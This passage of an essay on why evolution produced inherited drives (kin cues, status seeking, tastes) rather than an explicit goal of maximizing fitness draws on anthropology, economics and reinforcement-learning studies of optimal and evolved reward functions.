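If cuckoos took over 20 nests in 100, discriminating parents could mistakenly abandon up to nine of their 80 healthy broods and still do better than less discriminating ones. Selection can therefore favour a more discriminating rule where cuckoos are common enough or the signs are clear enough. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about two in five of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests.

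In humans, losing sexual interest in an unrelated childhood companion does much less harm than failing to recognize a sibling. The first mistake rules out one possible partner among many, while the second may lead to a child with a serious inherited disease. Living together was therefore a good enough cue of kinship as long as most children who grew up together were relatives.

### Status and reproduction

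If recent small-scale societies are a good guide, status brought ancestral men more children on average, but the relationship is weak. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They measured status by physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and their measures of reproductive success included men's numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, so differences in status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success. An advantage this small can still matter over hundreds of generations if the traits behind it are heritable.

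The correlation between men's status and reproductive success was about 0.18 for both foragers and settled farmers. This counts against the idea that status only began to help men reproduce when farming allowed some of them to accumulate land and herds. The link with surviving children was about a third weaker in monogamous societies, where a high-ranking man could not take several wives. Among males of other primate species, the overall correlation was 0.80, but that analysis covered only mating success.

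These studies measure men's status, not their desire for it. A healthy, capable man may win respect and also father more children without one causing the other. The figures also leave out women. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, on a people of the Bolivian Amazon, describes women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important. Among Tsimane men, both good fighters and respected men had more children within marriage, but only the respected men had fewer children die.

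### How people might sense their rank

Researchers haven't identified the cues for status as precisely as those for siblings. No single achievement could be the cue, because what earns respect varies too much. Hunting skill earns it in many small-scale societies, while technical ability earned it in a university research group described in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015). Other people's reactions are more consistent, since in both settings they listen to a respected person, seek their advice and give way to them.

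Deference is therefore a strong candidate, and people react sharply when they don't get it. Anderson and colleagues report that public insults provoke more violence than private ones. They also describe an analysis of 208 experiments in which tasks that exposed people to others' judgment raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks that did not. The audience's rank may matter too. Ermer (2008) found that men took bigger risks to recover lost money when they thought others of equal status were watching, but not when the observers were of higher or lower status.

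Attention from others is another possible cue to rank. Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found that thirsty male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. In a group like that, a monkey that others keep looking at probably ranks high. The cue is less reliable in people, who also stare at someone in disgrace.

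Winning or losing a fight can change an animal's behaviour even if it has no concept of rank. A male cricket that loses a fight usually avoids other males for hours. Hans Hofmann and Paul Stevenson found that a short flight restored a loser's willingness to fight. The cricket's nervous system evidently keeps some trace of defeat that an activity unrelated to fighting can erase.

People also learn a concept of status, which they can apply to a job title or a chess rating. It is harder to explain how a genome could attach a drive to a learned concept than to a visible cue such as a bowed head or an attentive face.

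### An end or a means

People might seek status without having evolved a separate drive for it. Melting Asphalt's *The Economics of Social Status* treats status as an intermediate good, something people can exchange for money, favours, sex or information. Anyone who wanted those things and could plan would soon learn to seek status. Anderson and colleagues themselves observe that the rewards of status in present-day societies are enough to make people widely desire it, whether or not they evolved a drive for it.

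Anderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people want status for itself. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, as distinct from power and wealth. People with more status in their own groups tend to be happier than others who feel equally liked and accepted. People also boast and avoid asking for help, neither of which makes them more popular. This is good evidence that status is more than a way to belong. But belonging is the only other motive they test in any detail, so their review doesn't rule out that people want status as a way to get money or sex.

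Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tried to separate status from money. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 30 cards. Each student chose how many cards to spend on a draw, and spending more improved their chance of winning. The winner then entered a lottery for $20, in which each leftover card improved the odds. In some sessions, the experimenters announced the winner of the first draw and encouraged the others to congratulate them.

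Students spent 16.1 cards on average without the public recognition and 17.7 with it. Both averages are above the 13 or so cards that each of the four players would do best to spend if all of them cared only about money. A player who spends more than that gains too little in the first draw to make up for worse odds in the lottery. Men accounted for the whole increase, going from 16.7 cards to 19.7, while women stayed at about 15.3. Huberman and colleagues conclude that the students valued recognition itself, since they separated afterwards and could not use it for anything.

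However, those three extra cards cost a man only about 25 cents in expected winnings, judging from the averages. The result also can't establish that people are born liking applause, because the students might have learned to enjoy it for its own sake after years in which praise came with other rewards. Evidence with higher stakes is harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey in which seven out of ten office workers said they would give up a pay rise for a better job title, but a better title can lead to a better-paid job later.

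People probably want status partly for itself and partly for what it brings, and neither motive is a desire for descendants. If people wanted status in order to have more children, we would expect those who had it to use it to have larger families when they could. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in modern industrial societies, richer men have only modestly more children than poorer men, largely because more of the poorer men have none. Where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, investing in status can even lead parents to have fewer children.

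## Whether ancestral brains could have represented fitness

An animal can detect sugar on its tongue, and a person can notice years of living with someone or another person's deference. Neither can detect reproductive success. A simple explanation for the missing fitness goal is therefore that ancestral brains could not have formed the idea of it. In steps, the argument is:

1. An animal can want reproductive success only if it has a concept of reproductive success.
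2. To have that concept, it must know that mating leads to birth, which animals are its relatives, and how its present actions affect its descendants much later.
3. Ancestral brains did not know these things.
4. So no ancestor could have wanted reproductive success, however useful that would have been.

The conclusion follows from the other three statements. How much it rules out depends on how good an animal's concept of reproductive success would need to be.

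### How much an animal would have to understand

Animals often behave in line with quantities they know nothing about. In 1976 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected to Hamilton's theory of kin selection on the grounds that many peoples have no words for fractions, so they could hardly work out that a first cousin's relatedness is one-eighth. Richard Dawkins replied that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms. Dawkins was right that favouring close relatives takes no arithmetic, as long as some cue, such as years of living together, correlates with relatedness. But his reply applies only to drives, because a planner with a fitness goal has to compare its options by how much reproductive success each would bring, and so must represent reproductive success somehow.

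Full inclusive fitness would be very hard to represent, and the arithmetic is only part of the difficulty. Tooby and Cosmides point out that fitness belongs to genes or inherited designs, not to individuals, because different sets of genes in one body can spread by different routes. For example, a man's Y chromosome spreads only through his sons, and his mitochondrial genes don't spread through his children at all, because children inherit those from their mothers. The goal of maximizing his fitness would be ambiguous unless it specified which genes counted. Hamilton published the concept of inclusive fitness only in 1964, so no early human or other animal can have wanted it under that description.

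But a fitness goal need not have been so exact. Several cruder aims would have come close to it in most circumstances.

| What the animal might want | What it would have to represent | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Live young of its own | Which young are its own | Whether they survive to breed |
| Many offspring reared to maturity | The same, over years | Whether they breed, and other relatives |
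| Many surviving grandchildren | Descent over two generations | Nieces, nephews and later generations |
| Inclusive fitness | Relatedness, expected numbers and rivals | Nothing |

A chimpanzee mother may already be capable of the first of these. She sees her infant born, recognizes it and carries it for years, and she need not know that mating led to its birth. An animal could therefore want offspring without understanding conception, so the requirement in the second step of the argument is too strict.

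An animal that wanted young but did not know that mating produces them would have no reason to mate, so it would still need a sexual drive. Its desire for young would affect only how it treated any it had, and would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary nurturing drive. A single goal could replace several drives only in an animal that knew how mating, feeding and care contributed to that goal.

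### What animals know about mating and birth

Gorillas often act as if they understood reproduction. Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from*, by the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth, describes silverbacks that guard females against rivals, and challengers that often kill a defeated male's infants before fathering their own. Gorillas also leave their families when they reach reproductive age, which prevents inbreeding. Koko, a captive gorilla who knew some sign language, appeared to take part in family planning. Her caretakers used words and diagrams to present four ways she might become a mother, and asked her to choose.

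Dunsworth doubts that Koko understood the options. Nobody can see fertilization happen, so understanding it requires the ability to imagine hidden causes. In a passage quoted by The Underground Thomist, a philosophy blog, she argues that chimpanzees, though clever, do not appear to have that ability. But there is very little direct evidence. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Do animals know that sex makes babies?*, Dunsworth found that nobody had studied the question. The closest work was Daniel Povinelli's research on whether apes understand gravity, which found no sign that they do. A 2016 commentary from the public radio station WPSU agreed with her that only humans understand where babies come from, although its writer knew of no evidence either way about whether people credit other animals with this knowledge.

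Experiments on mice give a better reason for doubt, because they show how an animal can treat its own young differently without any idea of fatherhood. Male house mice often kill pups they come across, but many stop about three weeks after mating, when their own litter would be due. Frederick vom Saal and colleagues kept males under artificial days shorter or longer than 24 hours. The males' behaviour changed after a certain number of these days, not a certain number of hours. Mating apparently starts a count of days in the male's nervous system, which protects his pups.

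An ape would also find the connection between mating and birth hard to discover. A gorilla's pregnancy lasts more than eight months, and many matings lead to no birth. People can compare their experiences with those of others, including earlier generations, but apes have no language for doing this.

### What people have believed about fathers

People did discover that sex leads to conception, though nobody knows when. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea are a possible exception. The Open University describes them as the most famous of several peoples who maintain that sex is unconnected to conception. Islanders told the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived among them during the First World War, that a spirit put the child into its mother's womb and that sex only opened the way. As evidence, they mentioned men who had come home after a year or more abroad to find new babies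 in the family. They also pointed out that their sows had litters even though they castrated the village boars. Malinowski thought wild boars had fathered the litters.

Edmund Leach argued in 1966 that Malinowski had mistaken a doctrine for ignorance. The islanders trace descent through mothers, and denying the father a part in conception fits that rule. Leach pointed out that Christians who believe in the virgin birth know how other women conceive. Melford Spiro replied that anthropologists need a reason for not taking people at their word, and that Leach had not given a good one. The dispute is hard to settle so long after Malinowski's visit, because the islanders would have married and raised children in much the same way on either account. If Malinowski was right, intelligent people managed to reproduce for many generations on their drives and customs alone.

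In lowland South America, many peoples know that sex causes pregnancy but believe that several men can father the same child. They think a fetus builds up from repeated contributions of semen, a belief anthropologists call *partible paternity*. Robert Walker and colleagues compared 128 societies in the region and estimated that partible paternity may be up to twice as common as belief in a single father. Among the Barí of Colombia and Venezuela, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found that 80 per cent of children with a recognized second father survived to the age of 15, compared with 64 per cent of other children. Second fathers may have helped by providing food, although healthier women may also have attracted more lovers.

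The Barí belief that a child can have more than one biological father could have led a man who wanted to spread his genes to support children who carried none of them. The children's mother would have benefited. How well a fitness goal worked would therefore have depended on how accurate the local theory of conception was, whereas a drive to care for the children of one's sexual partners requires no such theory.

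It is plausible that other animals don't know that sex leads to conception, but this is a shaky assumption about humans. Long before anyone understood relatedness, people in most societies knew that sex produces children, and they knew enough to want many children and grandchildren.

### Why "maximize fitness" gives so little guidance

Even an ancestor who understood conception would have struggled to act on a fitness goal. In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) considered a person who follows a simplified rule and always chooses whatever will produce more grandchildren by the end of her life. They asked how she would decide whether to eat fruit or faeces.

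An ancestral woman trying to maximize her number of descendants could not have learned from experience which diet to choose. If she ate fruit and ended up with six grandchildren, she still wouldn't know how many she would have had on another diet. She could compare herself with people who ate differently, but their lives would differ in many other ways too, and she would have to wait two generations for the result. She could choose by smell immediately, but only because she had inherited a dislike of certain smells, and then she would be following that dislike rather than calculating her fitness. In an emergency, such as facing a tiger, she would have many possible actions and no time to estimate how many grandchildren each would bring.

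She also has no single kind of mistake to learn from, because the best way to treat the same person depends on the situation. She should avoid mating with her brother, help him when he is hungry, and keep away from him when she has an infectious disease. What serves fitness also changes with age and sex. A woman past menopause can no longer have children, so she can add to her inclusive fitness only by helping relatives, while a man of the same age may still father a child.

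In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) concluded from this argument that a brain cannot contain a general rule like Dunbar's, to rear as many offspring as possible, because it would be like a chess program that contained only the instruction to win.

The comparison with chess counts only against a brain that has the goal of maximizing fitness and nothing else. Chess programs do aim to win, and they succeed because they also have the rules of chess, a way of looking ahead and a way of judging positions. The program AlphaZero learned to judge positions from the results of games against itself, though it needed about 44 million of them. A person has only one life to learn from, but she could rely on inherited tastes and other people's advice for most decisions, and think about grandchildren when choosing a husband or deciding whether to have another baby.

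The philosopher David Buller (2000) raised a related objection, in reply to a later argument by Symons that one general-purpose mechanism could no more solve all of an animal's problems than one organ could pump blood, digest food and nourish an embryo. Buller replied that a single mechanism can produce many different behaviours. Human planning certainly does, but a planner still needs to know what counts as success with a brother or a tiger, and Buller's point doesn't explain how it would know. Cosmides and Tooby's argument therefore gives good reason to think that a creature with a fitness goal would also have needed specialized drives, though it doesn't establish that such a goal could not have existed alongside them.

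### People who know how to have more children

Most people today can represent at least a crude version of a fitness goal. If their ancestors had failed to pursue fitness only because they lacked the concept, people who acquired the concept should have started to pursue it, but most have not. Symons observed that people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families, but hardly anyone copies them.

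Birth rates have fallen over most of the world. The United Nations estimates that the global average fell from about five births per woman in the 1950s to about 2.3 in the early 2020s, and South Korea's rate has dropped below one. Part of the fall is consistent with a fitness goal, since fewer children now die young, so parents need fewer births to raise the same number of adults.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested in Sweden whether having fewer children could eventually leave people with more descendants. They followed about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009. People with fewer children had descendants who did better at school and earned more, but they still had fewer descendants. There is little sign that most parents consider how family size will affect their number of great-grandchildren, though these parents may have considered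 it and misjudged the effect.

Learning about evolution doesn't seem to change what people want, either. The blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, finds that knowing how the desire for status or friends evolved does almost nothing to weaken it. Yet people still have children despite birth control, and some parents now even choose among embryos. Dynomight attributes much of the continued childbearing to culture, because many parents raise their children to value having a family.

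### Dynasties and planned lineages

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of AI, treats it as uncontroversial that people give up fitness for other things. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that would guide them to safe, well-stocked places even better, along with an adjustment to keep them just as attractive to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow lost their genomes but were otherwise unharmed. He accepts that many people want children very much, but he distinguishes loving one's children from wanting to spread one's genes.

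These thought experiments are good evidence that people do not want fitness alone, but weaker evidence that they give it no weight, since someone who wanted both descendants and scenery might also turn down the offer.

Critics reply, with some justification, that people have consciously planned for their bloodlines throughout history, and that this was the main aim of most noble families. According to the sinologist Robert van Gulik, women officials at China's Tang dynasty court recorded when the emperor had sex with each consort, when she menstruated and when she first showed signs of pregnancy. A court that kept such records clearly understood conception and wanted the emperor to have children.

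But noble families usually wanted an heir who would keep the name, land and title together, and this could conflict with having many descendants. European families often put younger sons into the Church and daughters into convents to avoid dividing the estate. One could defend even this as a long-term plan for having more descendants, since a single rich heir might support a larger family. Adoption is harder to defend that way, because Roman families without a son sometimes adopted an unrelated man to continue the house, although a nephew would have carried more of their genes.

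The critics also argue that humans must be pursuing fitness because they have become so much more numerous than other apes. Symons credits John Tooby with a more careful version, that people can't have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than before. This is a fair point about the results of people's behaviour, but it is little evidence of their motives, since chickens have also multiplied enormously without intending to. Population growth that everyone shares equally also raises no one's fitness relative to anyone else's.

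Some critics expect that the few people who now use technology to have as many children as possible will eventually outnumber everyone else. If the desire to do so is heritable, the critics may be right. But they are making a prediction about later generations, and they assume that most people alive today have other priorities.

People have long been able to think of having many descendants. In the Book of Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, and the people who first heard the story, well over two thousand years ago, must have understood why he would want them. A lack of concepts is probably enough to explain why no animal before humans planned its life around reproductive success, even if some mothers could have wanted live young. But it cannot explain why people, who have long had the concept, still mostly want other things. People already had their drives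 when they acquired the concept, and understanding reproduction did not remove those drives.

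## Why births and deaths cannot teach an animal what to do

Cosmides and Tooby argued that a woman who wanted as many descendants as possible could not have worked out the best diet by counting her grandchildren. Yet animals learn about food by trying different options and going back to whatever worked best. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes an experiment in which great tits chose repeatedly between two options with different, unknown chances of giving a reward. The birds gave up some reward early to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest total possible.

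An animal can learn much less about what to do from births than from meals, because births are few, come late, and don't show which earlier action caused them.

### Too few births to compare

Robson argued in the same paper that an animal that judged its options by counting offspring would sometimes settle on the worse one through bad luck, because no individual has enough offspring for the luck to even out. Food arrives far more often than offspring, so if selection has already matched an animal's liking for food to what food adds to reproduction, the animal can compare options by how much it gets to eat, with few or no mistakes.

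Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and picks at random if they tie. A gives more offspring than B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. The animal therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

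That error rate puts animals that experiment at a serious disadvantage. Counting only the offspring from the option they settle on, they average 14/9, or about 1.56, while animals born preferring A average 5/3, or about 1.67. If both types pass on their way of choosing, the animals born preferring A roughly double in number relative to the experimenters in ten generations.

More trials reduce the error rate slowly. It falls to 26 per cent with two trials of each option, 14 per cent with five, and 4.8 per cent with twelve, the fewest that bring it below 5 per cent. Twelve trials of each option make 24 in total, which would produce 36 offspring on average before the animal chose, while a couple in a stable population averages two.

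Real options, such as two slightly different diets, would usually differ much less than A and B do. The table shows how many trials of each option an animal would need in that case.

| Chance of two offspring with A | Chance with B | Trials of each for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 12 |
| 55% | 45% | about 135 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | about 540 |
| 51.5% | 48.5% | about 1,500 |
| 51% | 49% | about 3,400 |

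For small gaps, the number of trials needed is roughly 1.35/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the two chances, so halving the gap quadruples the trials needed. After *n* trials of each option, A's expected lead is *nd* offspring, while the random variation is typically about the square root of *n*/2. The lead has to be about 1.645 times that variation for luck to reverse it only one time in twenty.

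In the last row, A brings 1.51 offspring on average and B 1.49. No one could detect that difference from her own children. But in a population large enough that chance doesn't swamp the effect, the ratio of inherited preferences for A to inherited preferences for B would nearly quadruple in a hundred generations. Robson describes an inherited utility function as replacing one individual's experience with that of many.

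A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, so a shortage of offspring alone would not stop her from learning. But she leaves the eggs and never finds out which survived. Eggs from one spawning also share the same water and weather, so they are closer to a single trial than to a million.

### Late results and doubtful causes

A woman who conceives today will eat about 800 meals before she gives birth. She will also walk, sleep, quarrel and make friends, and she won't be able to tell from the birth which of these things helped. The final result comes many years later, if the child survives to have children of its own. In machine learning, the *credit-assignment problem* is the difficulty of tracing a result to the actions that caused it.

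A standard learning method called Q-learning makes the difficulty easy to see. The learner keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)].

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one.

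This method passes credit backwards one step at a time. When a learner that started with no expectations first finds food, only the act of eating gains value. On the next visit, the step that led to the food gains some too, so a ten-step route needs about ten meals before its first step gains value. If births were the only reward, a mother of five would have passed credit back only five steps. Other methods pass credit back over many steps at once, but they also credit any irrelevant actions along the way, and the learner would need many more births to tell which actions mattered.

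A drive shortens the delay between an action and its feedback. Sweetness rewards the eater within a second or so. Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a few moves ahead, so it scored the positions it could reach by the pieces left and their placement. Such scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, just as a taste for sugar reflects many complete lives.

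An animal killed by its own action learns nothing from it. Survivors can learn from a close call or from watching others die, but an animal that needs a close call with a leopard before it fears leopards takes a risk that an animal born afraid does not.

### The best reward for a limited learner

These arguments suggest that an animal would reproduce more if its rewards came from something other than reproduction. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested the idea by separating two things that engineers usually treat as one. The *fitness function* scores a whole life from the outside. The reward function supplies the signal that the learner, or agent, uses while it lives. An optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

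*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from reward *r* in an environment drawn at random, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E means the average over environments and histories. The definition depends on the learner as well as the world, so two animals with the same fitness function but different abilities could do best with different rewards.

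Their first experiment used a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners changed from one life to the next. Each time the agent ate, it gained one unit of fitness and stopped being hungry for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

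The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function looked like this:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Just fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

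Fitness came only from eating, yet the best reward function also made thirst unpleasant. The penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered. Under some other reward functions, agents spent far more time not thirsty but ate too seldom.

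The penalty helps a Q-learning agent because it makes drinking bring immediate relief. Otherwise, the agent would learn the value of water only after credit from a later meal had passed back along the whole route from the food to the water. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because the location changes from life to life and so can't be built into an inherited reward.

The simplest fitness-based reward, positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it cannot give small negative rewards for familiar actions. Such rewards make untried actions look better by comparison, so the agent explores.

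In a second experiment, agents had to open a box and eat the prey inside before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant when a box was half open, so agents practised opening empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Children are in a similar position. They can't reproduce for more than a decade, so births could not reward anything they practise in the meantime.

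If a set of reward functions includes the fitness-based one, the best function in the set can, by definition, do no worse. The experiments are informative because they show how the best one did better. The most dramatic case comes from a later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. An agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only on reaching it. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves using a model of the world that it built from experience, but the model did not keep track of which corridors the agent had just checked.

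An agent rewarded only for eating found an average of about one worm in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting worms where it had found one before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random found about 61. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent hadn't done recently. With it, the agent found about 409 worms, because the reward for novelty compensated for its mistaken expectations about where worms would be.

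Singh and colleagues accept that a fitness-based reward would eventually work for an agent with enough time, a stable world, and a learning method and perception good enough to find the best behaviour. They add that even this agent must be judged by its fitness over its whole life, including the time it spends learning. Their experiments also favoured the fitness-based reward, because eating stood in for reproduction and an agent could eat hundreds of times in its life, while births would have given it far less to learn from.

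### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In those experiments, the researchers wrote down a fitness function and searched for rewards that scored well on it. Natural selection has no such function, and neither does the simulation in Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024). Its agents moved around a flat world, gaining energy by eating and losing it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce, and those that were old or short of energy were more likely to die.

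Each newborn inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but nothing its parent had learned. It started life with a randomly set neural network. The reward function had only two parts, a weight on eating and a weight on effort, both close to zero in the first generation. After 300 to 400 generations, births and deaths alone had produced a liking for food. The weight on eating was positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10.

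The weight on effort became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, as fatigue does. In the other two it became strongly positive, so agents found exertion rewarding although it used up energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the positive weight gives newborns a reason to move before they have found any food, but somewhat disadvantages adults that already know how to forage. When they added poisonous food, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for ordinary food.

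Selection therefore set the most important reward correctly but the others only loosely. It was also less precise when survival was easy. In a smaller world with denser food, where agents lived about 19 times as long, the weight on eating rarely became large. These results don't show that a reward for births would have lost to other rewards, because the reward function couldn't include one. Singh's experiments are better evidence on that point, since they included rewards based on fitness. *Habitats* (2026) widens the range of possible rewards by evolving them as short computer programs that can keep track of earlier events, and trains a new agent on each new program.

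The same simulation method can produce something like an inborn fear. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), prey inherited a weight that determined how pleasant or unpleasant it was to see a predator. In three of five runs, the weight became negative in most of the prey, so they found the sight of a predator unpleasant before it had done any harm. In the other two it became positive, but those prey were also strongly attracted to one another and may have relied on living in groups. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had bigger mouths, which made it easier to catch prey.

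When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls, no fear evolved. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, which was serious but often survivable. The weight on seeing a pitfall became positive in all five runs, apparently because uneaten food collected around the pitfalls. The simulation can't show whether selection leaves survivable dangers for individuals to learn about, because the agents' reward function had no term for losing energy, so a fall gave them no penalty to learn from.

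### A reward that does track fitness

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on fitness itself, which should be hard if births and deaths are such poor training signals. At every step, each agent received a reward equal to the number of agents alive, itself included, with each agent weighted by the share of genes it had in common with the recipient. An agent with three living genetic copies of itself would receive 4 per step, and a relative with half its genes would add another 0.5. The reward is therefore close to a running count of the living copies of the agent's genes.

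Agents trained with a version of this reward first learned to survive, attacking everyone they met. As they got better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and later they stopped attacking their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. When the researchers prevented attacks within one family, that family ended up smaller, so the sacrifice helped spread the shared genes.

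This was possible because the program, unlike an animal, could read every agent's genes and detect which agents were alive, wherever they were. It used this information to compute a reward at every step, so an agent did not have to wait for a birth. Abrantes and colleagues describe the reward as "given by God" and say that it can exist only in a simulation. Delays were also short, because no agent lived for more than 50 steps.

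The program also used agents' deaths as feedback. A dying agent's last reward depended on how well its genes would do afterwards, which the program estimated from its surviving relatives' prospects. The dead agent couldn't use this feedback, but its relatives shared the same neural network and kept using it after the update. The researchers ran 400 worlds in parallel and pooled the experience. Training on a computer can therefore provide feedback far more often than any animal's births do.

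Even so, agents learned slowly when rewarded for the exact measure of fitness. A family that is bad at finding food takes a while to starve, and until then its reward hardly changes. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues often used a proxy they called a "sugary" reward, which counted the food that an agent and its relatives collected. The four stages of behaviour described above came from a run with that reward. The same stages appeared with the exact reward, but families took longer to learn and progress was less steady.

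There is no delay if every action has an immediate and known effect on fitness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), 64 agents played a game in which each could give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger one. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the other agent's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. The agents' choices of whom to help came to match Hamilton's rule. Each choice took one step and was rewarded at once. Rosseau and colleagues expect credit assignment to become a problem when they move their agents to a larger world, where a strategy takes many steps to carry out.

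This explains why an animal that learns by trial and error needs rewards more frequent than births, but it is a weaker explanation for an animal that plans. Someone who knows that food keeps her alive and that sex leads to children doesn't need to learn either from her own births, so she could want descendants and use what she knows to get them. People can also pool their experience. The Swedish study of family size had a sample large enough to average out much of the luck, but hardly anyone would use its results to decide how many children to have.

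## Why even a good planner benefits from inherited tastes

A hunter who knows that food keeps her alive still has to decide how much of a carcass to eat today. She can see how much meat there is and whether a leopard is nearby, and she remembers how hard game has been to find this month. But she can't know how often good months were followed by famine over thousands of years, or how much body fat helped people survive. Her ancestors left her no record of this, but those who liked fatty meat survived famines more often, so she inherited their taste for it.

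Economists compare this division of information to the one between a firm's owner and its manager. The owner sees the profits but not the daily work, so he designs a contract that makes the manager want to use her knowledge in his interest. In this *principal-agent problem*, the owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. Robson and Robalino, who credit the comparison to the game theorist Ken Binmore, put natural selection in the owner's place and the individual in the manager's. The individual knows where food is today. Information about how food affects reproduction has accumulated through selection, and it can reach her only through what she inherits.

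People aren't born knowing, for example, that the match between their own immune system and a partner's affects their children's health. Rayo and Robson cite research suggesting that well-matched partners smell good to each other, so smell guides their choice even if they don't know this.

### A taste that corrects a misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels model a single decision in which an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a risky chance to eat. The agent then reproduces with probability *p* if it accepted and *q* if it rejected. The true advantage of accepting is Δ = *p* − *q*, so the agent would do best to accept whenever Δ is positive.

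The agent doesn't know *p* or *q*. It has some evidence about each, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the advantage. It values reproducing at 1, and it may also get some enjoyment, *y*, from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts whenever

*y* + δ > 0.

An agent with *y* = 0 wants only to reproduce, and eats only because it believes eating will help it reproduce. A positive *y* is a taste for eating, and a negative *y* is a distaste for it.

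The best value of *y* depends on the cases in which the agent is indifferent, where δ = −*y*. Making the taste very slightly stronger would tip the agent into accepting in those cases and would change none of its other decisions. If accepting is on average the better choice there, agents with the stronger taste will reproduce more. If it is the worse choice, agents with a weaker taste will. The best taste is therefore the one at which the true advantage averages zero among the cases where the agent is indifferent:

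E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

This assumes that the true advantage, on average, never falls as the agent's estimate rises. Then having no taste for eating (*y* = 0) is best only if the agent's estimates are right at the margin, meaning that the true advantage averages zero when the agent estimates it at zero.

Suppose an agent always underrates eating by 0.1, so that the true advantage averages δ + 0.1. The formula gives *y* = 0.1. The table shows what the agent does with no taste, the best taste, and a taste that is too strong.

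| Estimated advantage | True advantage | No taste | Taste of 0.1 | Taste of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.05 | Refuses | Refuses | Eats (mistake) |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | Refuses (mistake) | Eats | Eats |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Eats | Eats | Eats |

A taste of 0.1 exactly offsets the agent's error. The agent still uses its own judgement and refuses food when the danger looks great enough.

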